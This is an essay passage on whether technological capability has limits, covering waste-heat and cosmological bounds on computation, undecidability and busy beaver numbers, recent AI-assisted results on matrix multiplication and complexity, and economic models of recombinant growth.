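Heat might limit how many machines people can run on Earth, even if the machines become much better, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The economist Wim Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, adopts a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy. Humanity uses about 18 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 121,500 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use keeps growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century, it will exceed the absorbed sunlight within 400 years. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so raising the Earth's average from 15°C to 100°C, where the oceans would boil, would take (373/288)⁴, or 2.8, times the present input. At that growth rate, people would supply the extra 220,000 terawatts after about 414 years.

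Naudé then supposes that artificial superintelligence raises economic growth to 35% a year, and concludes that the oceans would boil about 26 years after its invention. But he also assumes that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast as the economy, which gives 31.5% a year and about 30 years. The calculation shows that energy use on Earth cannot keep growing this fast, but it does not predict that people would let the growth continue. By the same formula, waste heat would warm the planet by one degree when energy use reached around 1,700 terawatts, over ninety times present use. At 31.5% a year, that would take about 14 years, leaving people roughly another 15 to stop the growth before the oceans boiled.

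Balbi and Lingam give a more careful estimate of when waste heat would make a planet uninhabitable. Waste heat currently adds only about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases. They consider warming of about 6 degrees, which might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and about 42 degrees, which might cause a planet to lose its water to space. If energy use grows by around 1% a year, they estimate that planets would become uninhabitable within about a thousand years of the start of industrial growth. Counted from 1800, their warming formula gives about 970 years to reach 6 degrees and about 1,200 to reach 42. At 2% a year, which is closer to the historical average, both times are about half as long.

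Because growth is exponential, the result depends little on details. Cutting waste heat to a tenth would add only about 230 years at 1% annual growth.

Solar power partly solves this problem, since panels add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the Earth would otherwise have reflected, which is at most about 30% of the power they collect. Forethought estimates that solar panels on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy people now use. In Balbi and Lingam's simple model, perfectly black panels that collected this much would warm the planet by about 9 degrees. The real figure could well be smaller, because the model assumes that panels replace a surface as reflective as the Earth's average, including clouds, and the ocean reflects much less. The warming would still be large enough to make it doubtful that people would want to build all the panels.

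This heat limit applies to a planet's output, not its inhabitants' technological knowledge. A civilization could move its industry into space and radiate the heat away from where anyone lives, so a planet close to its heat limit might have inhabitants who are far from technological maturity or reached it long ago.

### Limits set by the expanding universe

A civilization that leaves its planet is limited by how much it can reach and how long its energy lasts. If dark energy stays constant, the civilization can never reach anything beyond a horizon roughly 16 billion light years away. People can observe out to 46.4 billion light years, so they can reach less than 5% of the galaxies they can see (Toby Ord, *The Edges of Our Universe*, 2021). That share keeps shrinking, and after about 150 billion years nothing will be able to travel between our small group of galaxies and any other.

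Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, argued that a finite store of energy could support endless thought. He wrote before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He assumed that a mind could run on any suitable material, and that a creature at half the temperature would live at half the speed but otherwise notice no difference. Such a creature would give off heat at a quarter of the rate, because it would take half as many steps each second and use half as much energy for each. A colder creature would therefore get more thought out of each joule.

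Cooling alone is not enough, however, because the maximum rate at which a body can radiate heat falls as *T*³, while the creature's heat production falls only as *T*². A creature that kept cooling would eventually be unable to get rid of its heat. Dyson proposed that it hibernate for longer and longer periods and keep radiating while asleep. If the fraction of time it spends awake falls in proportion to *T*, then the time it experiences is proportional to ∫ *T*² d*t* and the energy it uses to ∫ *T*³ d*t*. If the temperature falls as 1/√*t*, the first integral becomes ∫ d*t*/*t*, which grows without limit, and the second becomes ∫ d*t*/*t*^(3/2), which stays finite, so the creature would be able to think forever on a finite supply of energy.

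Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, replied that accelerating expansion would stop life from lasting forever on finite energy by growing ever colder. If dark energy has a constant density, the cosmic horizon fills space with faint radiation at a fixed temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A creature cannot get colder than this without using energy for refrigeration. Once its temperature stops falling, each waking moment uses a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store lasts for only a finite number of moments.

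They also think Dyson's plan would fail in a universe without constant dark energy, because a hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. Their argument about memory is better. A civilization that can collect only a finite amount of matter has only a finite number of states to compute with. Once its memory is full, it must either repeat itself or erase something, which uses energy. Reversible computing can avoid using energy for erasure, but it cannot produce an unlimited number of new thoughts.

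According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted that his scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, but he answered the other objections by proposing analog computers in place of digital ones. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney found that under some kinds of dark energy the radiation from the horizon cools just fast enough for life to go on. The signs that dark energy is weakening therefore matter here too, though they are not firm enough to revive Dyson's plan.

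In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculated how much computing would be possible if dark energy is constant. They consider a civilization that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Energy sent from more than halfway to the horizon would never get back, so the civilization could use only an eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion of the universe weakens the returning beams, and on average an eighth of their energy arrives. That leaves 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. At 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, Landauer's formula gives a total of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future. Reaching this number from a single bit takes about 400 doublings, so if computing power doubled every 18 months, the growth would have to stop within 600 years.

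The estimate is generous because it includes dark matter, which nobody knows how to collect. It also limits the gain from Bostrom's suggestion that a civilization should save its energy for a colder universe. Waiting could increase the number of bits erased per joule by a factor of at most about 10³⁰.

### Efficiency, quantity and variety

If the physics is right, these calculations are strong evidence that quantities such as operations per second, work per unit of heat and total computation have maximum values. Barnett and colleagues' valley floor, or Bostrom's box, therefore has at least some fixed limits. Engineers are already within a factor of two or three of Carnot's limit, but several orders of magnitude from the limit for irreversible chips.

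Engineers cannot work out from a physical limit how close to it they can get. Bostrom's sceptic, who thinks that some possible technologies are too difficult for anyone to develop, can accept every number here. The calculations also don't show what kinds of things people can do. The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on heat engines in 1824, and it still holds, but nobody could have inferred from it whether there would be radio or antibiotics.

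If a civilization's total computation is finite, it can make only a finite number of discoveries. Deutsch would then be wrong to expect endless progress, at least if dark energy stays constant. There would also be a best level of technology that the civilization could reach with that computation, which would give the definition of technological maturity a maximum to refer to.

A civilization might reach the maximum because it runs out of energy, though, rather than things to invent. With 10¹²⁰ steps, it could check every design that takes up to about 400 bits to describe, which is 50 characters of plain text. It would have to find longer designs by insight.

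## Does endless mathematics mean endless technical capability?

Bostrom counts sorting algorithms as technology, so a new mathematical method can be an invention. Logicians have proved that there will always be mathematical truths nobody has proved, but it is much less clear that some of them will always lead to useful new methods. If they do, people will always have something left to invent, whatever limits physics places on machines.

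### Why mathematics never runs out

Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem, which Dyson tried to apply to physics, is easiest to understand through a result that Alan Turing proved five years later. Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If someone could write such a program, H, they could also write another, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. If H predicts that it would stop, D runs forever. Otherwise D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

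Gödel's result follows from Turing's proof that no computer can determine, for every program, whether it stops. A computer can check a proof, so it can also search through every possible proof in order of length. If some list of true axioms that a computer can use were enough to settle whether each program stops, this search would eventually find the answer for any given program, which Turing showed to be impossible. So every such list leaves some questions open. Mathematicians can add an axiom to answer one of them, but the longer list will have gaps too.

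The busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, are a concrete case. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s according to a short table of rules. Each row of the table is a "state". Among the *n*-state machines that eventually stop when started on a blank tape, S(*n*) is the largest number of steps any of them takes. Every S(*n*) is a definite whole number, but no program can calculate all of them. If one could, it could also tell whether any *n*-state machine stops on a blank tape, which no program can do. It would only have to run the machine for S(*n*) steps, because a machine still going after that would never stop.

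The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with n states can take, starting from a blank tape, before it stops. S(4) is 107. In 1989 two researchers found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could prove that this was the longest run of any five-state machine that stops. An online collaboration finished the proof in 2024, giving the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. Finding S(6) may be hopeless, since it is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Programmers have also built a 748-state machine that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, nobody can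 use them to prove that this machine runs forever, so nobody can use them to work out S(748).

### From theorems to abilities

Knowing S(5) lets people answer questions about five-state machines and do almost nothing else. A larger busy beaver number could in principle settle Goldbach's conjecture, the famous unproven claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine with a few dozen states can search for a counterexample, and anyone who knew S for that many states would know how long to run it before concluding that none exists. But the run would take vastly longer than any civilization could last, so the knowledge would be useless for this purpose.

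Turing's result also depends on the endless tape. A real device with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states. Without outside input, it must either halt or begin repeating itself within 2ⁿ steps, like Palessandro's finite systems, and people could in principle find out which by waiting. If the Bekenstein bound holds, a whole civilization is also limited to finitely many states, so it can do only finitely many different things.

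That number is enormous even for very simple devices. A device that accepts 8 bits, the size of one letter in a simple text file, has 256 possible inputs. If it answers yes or no to each, there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, different ways to answer them all. With 9 bits there are about 10¹⁵⁴ ways, far more than the 10¹²⁰ steps that Krauss and Starkman estimate as the limit for a civilization's entire future.

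But each of these devices is a table of 512 answers, and a programmer who knew which answers to put in it could build it in minutes. The programmer already has the capability, like the chemist who can make any protein on request. So the devices do not represent 10¹⁵⁴ abilities in any interesting sense, and their number gives little support to the view that capability is endless. Finding out which tables are worth having could keep a civilization busy, but that depends on how good its methods of finding them can get.

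### A worked example: multiplying matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices is one of the most common tasks computers perform. The ordinary method for two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications, since each of the *n*² entries in the answer is a sum of *n* products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger ones, and the work then grows as *n* to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

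Mathematicians have been trying to lower this exponent ever since. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. By 1990 it was down to 2.376. Over the next 36 years it fell by less than 0.005, to the 2.371177 that Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) reached in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. This looked like a ceiling, and there was a theorem to explain it. *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024) notes that the approach everyone was using, with its usual starting point, could never get below 2.3078.

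That limit applied only to the approach. An OpenAI model took a different one and produced a proof that the exponent is at most 2.25, which OpenAI published in October 2026. Several human researchers have since reproduced the proof, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Shpilka (2026) explains it in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

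| Method | Exponent | Doubling *n* multiplies the work by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplication | 3 | 8 |
| Strassen (1969) | 2.807 | 7 |
| Coppersmith and Winograd (1990) | 2.376 | 5.19 |
| Dupont and colleagues (August 2026) | 2.371 | 5.17 |
| OpenAI (October 2026) | 2.25 | 4.76 |
| Minimum set by the size of the answer | 2 | 4 |

On 24 November OpenAI went further and claimed that 2.25 is the exact answer. The proof assumes that a faster method exists, uses it to shrink a certain kind of network repeatedly, and ends up with a network smaller than another theorem allows. If the proof is right, multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 grids takes at least 5 × 10⁸ multiplications or divisions. The ordinary method takes 10¹², so no method could ever improve on it by more than a factor of 2,000 at that size. Strassen's method already improves on it by a factor of about six.

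As of 30 November, Maier had found no independent check of this lower bound. OpenAI has a version that proof-checking software can verify, but it leaves out division. The claim also covers only methods that add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers or other quantities, treating each one as a single unit. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out that there is no such proof for circuits that work directly on bits, so a computer might still beat the bound by working on the numbers' digits.

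The fastest methods on paper are useless in practice, because the exponent doesn't reflect how much work each step takes. Suppose a method with exponent 2.25 needed a trillion times as much work per step as the ordinary one. It would be faster only for grids with more than 10¹⁶ rows, and a grid that size would have 10³² entries, far more than all the computers on Earth can store.

Small improvements at small sizes are more likely to be useful. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's trick used twice takes 49. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 of the 54 grid sizes tested and matched it for 38. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*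 (2025) describes a version, found soon afterwards, that avoids complex numbers.

Even this gain is hard to achieve in practice. The best total in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) is 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, which gives about 7.375 × *n*^2.792 operations for large grids. A common form of Strassen's method takes about 6 × *n*^2.807, so the new method uses fewer operations only for grids with more than roughly a million rows.

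So 57 years of excellent mathematics have somewhat reduced the number of steps needed to do something people could already do. That can matter a great deal, because faster calculation makes better weather forecasts and larger AI systems practical. But if Bostrom's conjecture is right, this kind of progress will eventually end, and in this case mathematicians may have found its limit.

### Problems with no best method

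Some problems have no best method of solution. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that there are problems for which every program that solves them is far slower than some other program. For one such problem, if a program takes 2ᵗ steps, another takes only about *t*, another takes about the logarithm of *t*, and so on without end. This would seem to mean that inventors could keep finding improvements forever.

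Blum's speedup theorem gives only limited support to the idea that technical capability is endless. Under the theorem, some problems have no fastest program, because every program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. But Blum constructed those problems to have this property, and nobody is known to need a solution to one. Each faster program can also have finitely many exceptions, so it may be faster only on inputs too long for anyone to write down. A civilization with limited memory can store only finitely many programs and inputs, so some program must have the best worst-case running time. Blum also showed that there is no general way to find the faster programs, even though they exist.

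Matrix multiplication could have had a milder form of this problem. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) notes that there might have been a series of methods with exponents 2.1, 2.01, 2.001 and so on, with no best one. Engineers could then have kept improving their methods forever, but gained almost nothing after the first few steps.

A more practical difficulty is that people may have the best method and be unable to tell. Gregory Chaitin proved that any given list of true axioms is enough to prove only finitely many programs to be the shortest that do their job. There are infinitely many shortest programs, so nearly all of them cannot be proved shortest from those axioms. A civilization that has reached its technological limit might therefore keep looking for improvements that do not exist.

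### How much searching is possible?

A finite set of possible capabilities could still take longer to explore than a civilization lasts, if the only way to find the good designs were to try them one by one. A one-megabyte program has eight million bits, and trying every design is feasible only up to about 400 bits. Whether a civilization could find good long designs depends on how much of the search it can avoid through cleverness.

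This is roughly what the P versus NP problem is about. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly, as with a Sudoku. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the two classes were the same, and someone had a practical method, engineers could find any design they knew how to check. Most computer scientists think the classes are different. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported in late November that the question was still publicly open, and that a proof that P equals NP might not provide a method fast enough to use. A method that took *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would count as quick, but it would need 10³⁰⁰ steps for a problem with a thousand parts.

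There has been progress on an easier relative of the P versus NP problem that concerns calculations using only addition and multiplication. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI, released on the same day in November, that one such calculation needs more steps than any fixed power of *n*. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is far more than the proofs show to be necessary. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

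Engineers could not tell from that proof which of their own problems are hard in practice. Scheduling airline crews and laying out circuits on a chip are both as hard as anything in NP in the worst case. Airlines and chip designers still do these tasks routinely, because the cases that come up in practice have patterns a program can use.

Quantum computers do not raise this limit much. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps, and four other computer scientists had already proved that no quantum computer can do better without information about where to look. After *k* steps, an ordinary computer has a *k*/*N* chance of having found the right possibility, while a quantum computer's chance grows roughly as *k*²/*N*. With 10¹²⁰ steps a quantum computer could search 10²⁴⁰ possibilities, which raises the longest designs a civilization could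 search exhaustively from 400 bits to 800, or 100 characters of text. Quantum computers can do much better on problems with the right structure, such as factoring large numbers, but only after somebody has found that structure.

All this supports a modest form of the open-ended view. No civilization will ever examine more than a tiny fraction of the designs it could build, so there may always be a better one that it has missed, and Deutsch's optimism could be justified in practice for as long as anybody is around. But the missed designs need not be *much* better. Chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ possible positions and nobody has solved it, yet the strongest programs draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position. They are probably close to perfect play, and people will keep finding new ideas in chess without winning many more games. Technology might be like chess, or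 it might have large improvements hidden where nobody has a reason to look.

### Has faster proof brought new abilities?

AI has recently made theorems much easier to prove, which gives a rough test of whether a lack of theorems is holding technology back. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a typical result took about as much computing power as three hours of OpenAI's most expensive chatbot. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Human mathematicians are also using AI more. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that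 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using it in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggested that such advances could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. That may happen, but the most famous results so far have barely changed what people can do. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof, made with the company's AI system Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out. Cryptographers need large primes, and in 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for them that was guaranteed to work only if a more general form of the hypothesis was true. Instead of waiting for a proof, programmers used a variant with a negligible chance of error, and since 2002 there has been a fast test that doesn't depend on any unproven hypothesis.

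The claimed results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model flowing liquids and gases, are similar. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes a paper claiming that, under these equations, a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed. Real fluids are made of molecules and cannot do this, so the proof would show where the equations fail, and engineers would still use them for aircraft and pipes.

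Many of the other results are limits on what can be done, such as the lower bound on matrix multiplication. A claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would mean that, unless P equals NP, computers cannot quickly find even good approximate answers to certain problems. OpenAI has also claimed that the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, can be computed in about *N*√(log *N*) steps but no fewer, compared with *N* log *N* for the standard method. For a million numbers, that would be at most a four- or fivefold saving, before counting the extra work in each step.

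Codebreaking is the best candidate for a new ability gained from mathematics. Willison (2026) mentions weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic found with Claude at a cost of $100,000. Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies have larger unpublished discoveries of this kind, though he is relying on what others have told him and does not know the details. Basu and Sabin write that AI has not publicly broken any widely used encryption. If it did, some people could read messages that they cannot read now, but everyone would lose a way of keeping secrets until they replaced it.

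Understanding may also be a bottleneck. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said one of the October papers was so unintelligible that a journal editor would have thrown it away. Engineers can run an algorithm without knowing why it works, but they will struggle to adapt an idea that nobody can follow.

In any case, a few months is too short a test. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or was likely to for many years. Thirty-seven years later, three computer scientists based a practical system of public-key encryption on number theory, using facts about prime numbers known since the eighteenth century.

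## How large is the space of useful inventions?

The people who built that encryption system combined old number theory with computers, and economists think most inventions arise in roughly this way. They call growth from combining existing ideas recombinant growth. The number of possible combinations is enormous, but most may be worthless, and the good ones may not keep getting better. Inventors could therefore run out of useful new combinations, though some people conclude from the sheer number that they never will.

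There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways to pair *n* ideas, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 200 ideas give 19,900. If inventors can combine any number of ideas at once, and each idea is either included or not, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so every new idea doubles the total. With 266 ideas there are about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Weitzman's model

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared inventors to plant breeders, who cross existing varieties to get new ones. Breeders can then cross a successful new variety with others. Similarly, once somebody had invented the light bulb, others could use it in desk lamps and headlights.

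In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Clancy imagines inventors who start with 100 ideas and test every pair. 1% of the pairs turn out to be useful and join the stock of ideas, and the inventors then test all the pairs they haven't tried. Each test costs $1 million.

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Cost of testing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
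| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion |

The American economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020, so the sixth round would have cost Americans less than a tenth of that year's income, and the seventh more than seven years' income. From then on, inventors have more ideas than they can test, so extra ideas make no difference and growth depends on how much people spend on research. Successful inventions make people richer, and they can spend part of the extra income on more research, so the economy can keep growing at a steady percentage rate.

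Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit to growth is people's ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form", rather than a shortage of ideas. This weakens attempts to refute Bostrom by counting combinations, because if a civilization only ever has the resources to test a tiny share of its combinations, it gains nothing from having more of them.

The steady growth also requires the useful share to stay at 1%, and we have no particular reason to expect that. If ideas get harder to combine as they become more complicated, growth can stop. If they get easier to combine, growth can become infinite in a finite time. Weitzman's model allows all three outcomes, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

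It also treats every useful idea as equally useful, but people valued the light bulb because it was better than a candle, not because it gave them a second source of light.

### Jones's recipes

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) asks how good the best idea is. He compares ideas to recipes made from a list of ingredients and treats each recipe's productivity as a random draw from a probability distribution. People use only the best recipe they have found, so the best draw so far is the state of technology.

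Suppose people have tried *K* recipes, and let *p* be the share of all possible recipes that are more productive than some level *x*. The chance that none of the *K* recipes beats *x* is (1 − *p*)ᴷ, which is close to e^(−*m*) when *p* = *m*/*K* and *K* is large. So the share of recipes that would beat the current best is usually around 1/*K*, whatever the distribution looks like. After 100 tries, the next recipe has about a 1% chance of setting a record, and after a million tries, about a one in a million chance. Jones compares this to the weather, where the chance that today is the hottest of *K* days is 1/*K* if the climate isn't changing.

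How much better each record is than the last depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly recipes become rarer as they get better. Consider three simple cases. With a heavy tail, the share of recipes better than *x* is 1/*x*². With a thin tail, it is e^(−*x*). The third case has the same thin tail, except that no recipe is better than 20. The table shows the level that one recipe in *K* exceeds, which is roughly how good the best of *K* recipes will be.

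| Recipes tried | Heavy tail | Thin tail | Thin tail with a maximum of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 18.4 | 18.2 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 23.0 | 20.0 |

With the heavy tail, trying a hundred times as many recipes always makes the best one ten times better. The economist Samuel Kortum showed in 1997 that this gives steady growth if the number of recipes people try grows at a steady percentage rate. With the thin tail, trying a hundred times as many always adds 4.6 to the best one, a shrinking percentage gain, so growth would fade away.

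Jones's main result is that combining ingredients can sustain growth even when the distribution of recipe quality has a thin tail. In his model, researchers add ingredients, and each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. With 10 ingredients there are about a thousand recipes, and the best has a quality of about 6.9. With 20, 40 and 80 ingredients, the best quality is about 13.9, 27.7 and 55.5. Technology, measured by the best recipe, doubles whenever the number of ingredients doubles, so steady growth in ingredients produces steady growth in technology.

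Combining ideas doesn't produce steady exponential growth for every thin-tailed distribution. Jones gives the example of the Gompertz distribution, whose tail is so thin that technology would improve by only a constant amount each year. With the lognormal distribution, the tail is a little too thick and growth keeps accelerating.

### Why past growth can't reveal a maximum

The third case is a simple model of a technological ceiling. If the maximum is 20, then 10, 20, 40 and 80 ingredients give a best recipe of about 6.9, 13.9, 20 and 20. People in that world would see their technology double each time the number of ingredients doubled, then stop improving almost at once. Until shortly before it stopped, their history would look the same as in a world without a maximum.

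Studying the recipes already tried wouldn't reveal the maximum, since none of them is better than the current best. Someone who has tried a million recipes can learn how common fairly good recipes are, but can only guess about recipes too rare to turn up in a million tries. Even after 100 million tries, the two thin-tailed worlds differ by only 0.2, while luck typically moves the best recipe by about 1.3 either way.

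Counting records wouldn't help either. The chance that the *K*th try sets a record is about 1/*K* for any distribution, so people should expect about 14 records in their first million tries whether or not there is a maximum. A civilization just below the maximum would keep setting records, but by tiny margins. Slowing growth wouldn't prove that there is a maximum, because growth also slows if ideas follow a Gompertz distribution, which has no maximum.

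Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year. Steady growth could then last up to about 115 more years if the maximum is ten times the present level, and up to about 230 if it is a hundred times. Two centuries of past growth are compatible with either maximum, and with no maximum at all. Jones's theorem about steady growth assumes that there is no maximum, but he notes that his result about records also applies to distributions that have one.

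Physics sometimes lets us calculate a limit on improvement that we can't get from the recipes. No lamp can produce more than 683 lumens of visible light per watt, and the limit for white light is lower. A candle gives less than one lumen per watt and a good LED lamp gives about 200. A plot of lamp efficiency over the last two centuries would show rapid improvement and no sign of a limit, but lamps can't become even four times as efficient as today's good LEDs. Nobody knows a comparable limit for most of the things people value, such as medicine or education.

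### Is the tail thin?

Jones thinks the history of patents supports a thin tail. If the tail is thin, each new record is only slightly better than the last, so steady growth takes more and more valuable inventions each year, whereas a constant number would be enough if the tail were heavy and each record were a big improvement. The United States granted its own inventors about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits a heavy tail. But in 2019 it granted 390,000, about half of them to foreigners, and economists who searched the text of patents for "breakthroughs" found over twenty times as many a year at the end of the twentieth century as at the start.

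Changes in patent law may explain some of the rise, and the number of breakthroughs was roughly flat from 1950 to 1980, as Jones acknowledges. The evidence still somewhat favours a thin tail, but it doesn't bear on whether there is a maximum. In both thin-tailed worlds, continued growth requires a growing stream of small improvements.

Jones's model also needs a steady supply of new ingredients. A study of two centuries of American patents, quoted in *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress* (Klein 2015), found that inventors now create new building blocks much more slowly than they used to, though they can still combine the old ones in a "practically infinite" number of ways. This slowdown isn't necessarily fatal to the model, because a finished recipe can serve as an ingredient. It would be a bad sign, though, if finished recipes made worse ingredients than new building blocks.

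The bigger worry is whether anyone could check so many recipes. Jones replies that people can dismiss most of them with little thought, and repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof: "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" Chess grandmasters also ignore nearly all possible moves and still often find the best one. But Clancy points out that if checking each recipe takes even a little effort, growth slows in the thin-tailed case, because the number of recipes to check grows much faster than the resources for checking them.

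If a civilization used all of Krauss and Starkman's 10¹²⁰ steps of computation to check recipes, one per step, the best recipe in the thin-tailed example would be about 276, which is 20 times better than the best of the first million. With the heavy tail, it would be about 10⁶⁰. So if the tail is thin, a civilization with no clever way of choosing recipes has a fairly low ceiling in practice, even if the distribution has no maximum. How far it could get beyond that would depend on how many recipes it could rule out without checking them.

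### A long quiet period and then an explosion

Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible also has a mathematical version. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study how many kinds of object there will be if people keep combining the ones they have. TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible". If there are *M* kinds of object now, then at the next step there will be

*M*(1 − *μ*) + Σ *α*ᵢ · C(*M*, *i*),

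where *μ* is the share of objects that become extinct or obsolete, C(*M*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* objects out of *M*, and *α*ᵢ is the share of those combinations that produce something new. The sum runs from *i* = 2 up to *M*.

If nothing becomes obsolete and every combination works, two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸. If only one combination in 10,000 works, it takes about 7,800 steps to get from two objects to ten billion, and the number barely grows for most of that time. Each new object at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the wait for the next one is at most half as long. Even infinitely many such waits add up to a finite time, and in continuous-time versions of the equation the number of objects becomes infinite after a finite time.

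Obsolescence only delays the explosion, unless its rate exceeds a critical value, in which case everything eventually dies out. In one example, Cortês and colleagues set the rate at 99.98% of the critical value, and the explosion came after 686 steps, compared with 85 without obsolescence.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a model of this kind to explain the Industrial Revolution. They say that people have been combining and modifying things in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and that this was certain to produce a very long period of slow change and then a sudden takeoff. This is a neat explanation of why growth was slow for so long, but it doesn't explain why the takeoff happened in Britain. The equation also fits the last hundred years badly, since income per person has grown at a fairly steady rate rather than accelerating.

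A version by Cortês and colleagues might fit better. In it, people mostly improve single objects and rarely combine them. The number of objects grows steadily until combinations take over, and the steady phase gives "essentially no warning" of the explosion. With the ceiling of 20, steady growth also gave no warning of the stop. A century of steady growth is therefore weak evidence about what comes next.

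None of these equations can hold for long, since no civilization could make 10³⁸ kinds of object. Cortês and colleagues suggest that the number of inventors limits the growth, which is close to Weitzman's answer, but they leave that version for future work. They also count every object equally, so a new kind of paperweight adds as much as the first antibiotic. The equations might describe how the variety of things grows, but they give little information about how much people can do with them.

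### Searching with AI

If there are too many combinations to try, a better way of choosing among them could matter more than new ideas. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) treats AI as a tool for predicting which combinations are worth trying. For example, companies use it to pick out molecules that might make good drugs.

In their model, each researcher can draw on only part of what humanity knows, and a number *θ* measures how well researchers can search the combinations of what they know. A researcher with 200 ideas makes twice as many discoveries as one with 100 if *θ* is zero, and about a thousand times as many if *θ* is 0.1. So a small improvement in searching could greatly increase the number of discoveries.

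Agrawal and colleagues assume that *θ* falls back towards zero as knowledge grows, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any search tool. Under this assumption, better AI speeds up discovery for a while but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. They point out that if *θ* stayed even slightly above zero, the growth rate would rise without limit, so the long-run result depends on the assumption. No AI could check every combination of a few hundred ideas, but AlphaFold succeeded without checking every possible protein shape, and nobody knows how far that sort of learning can go.

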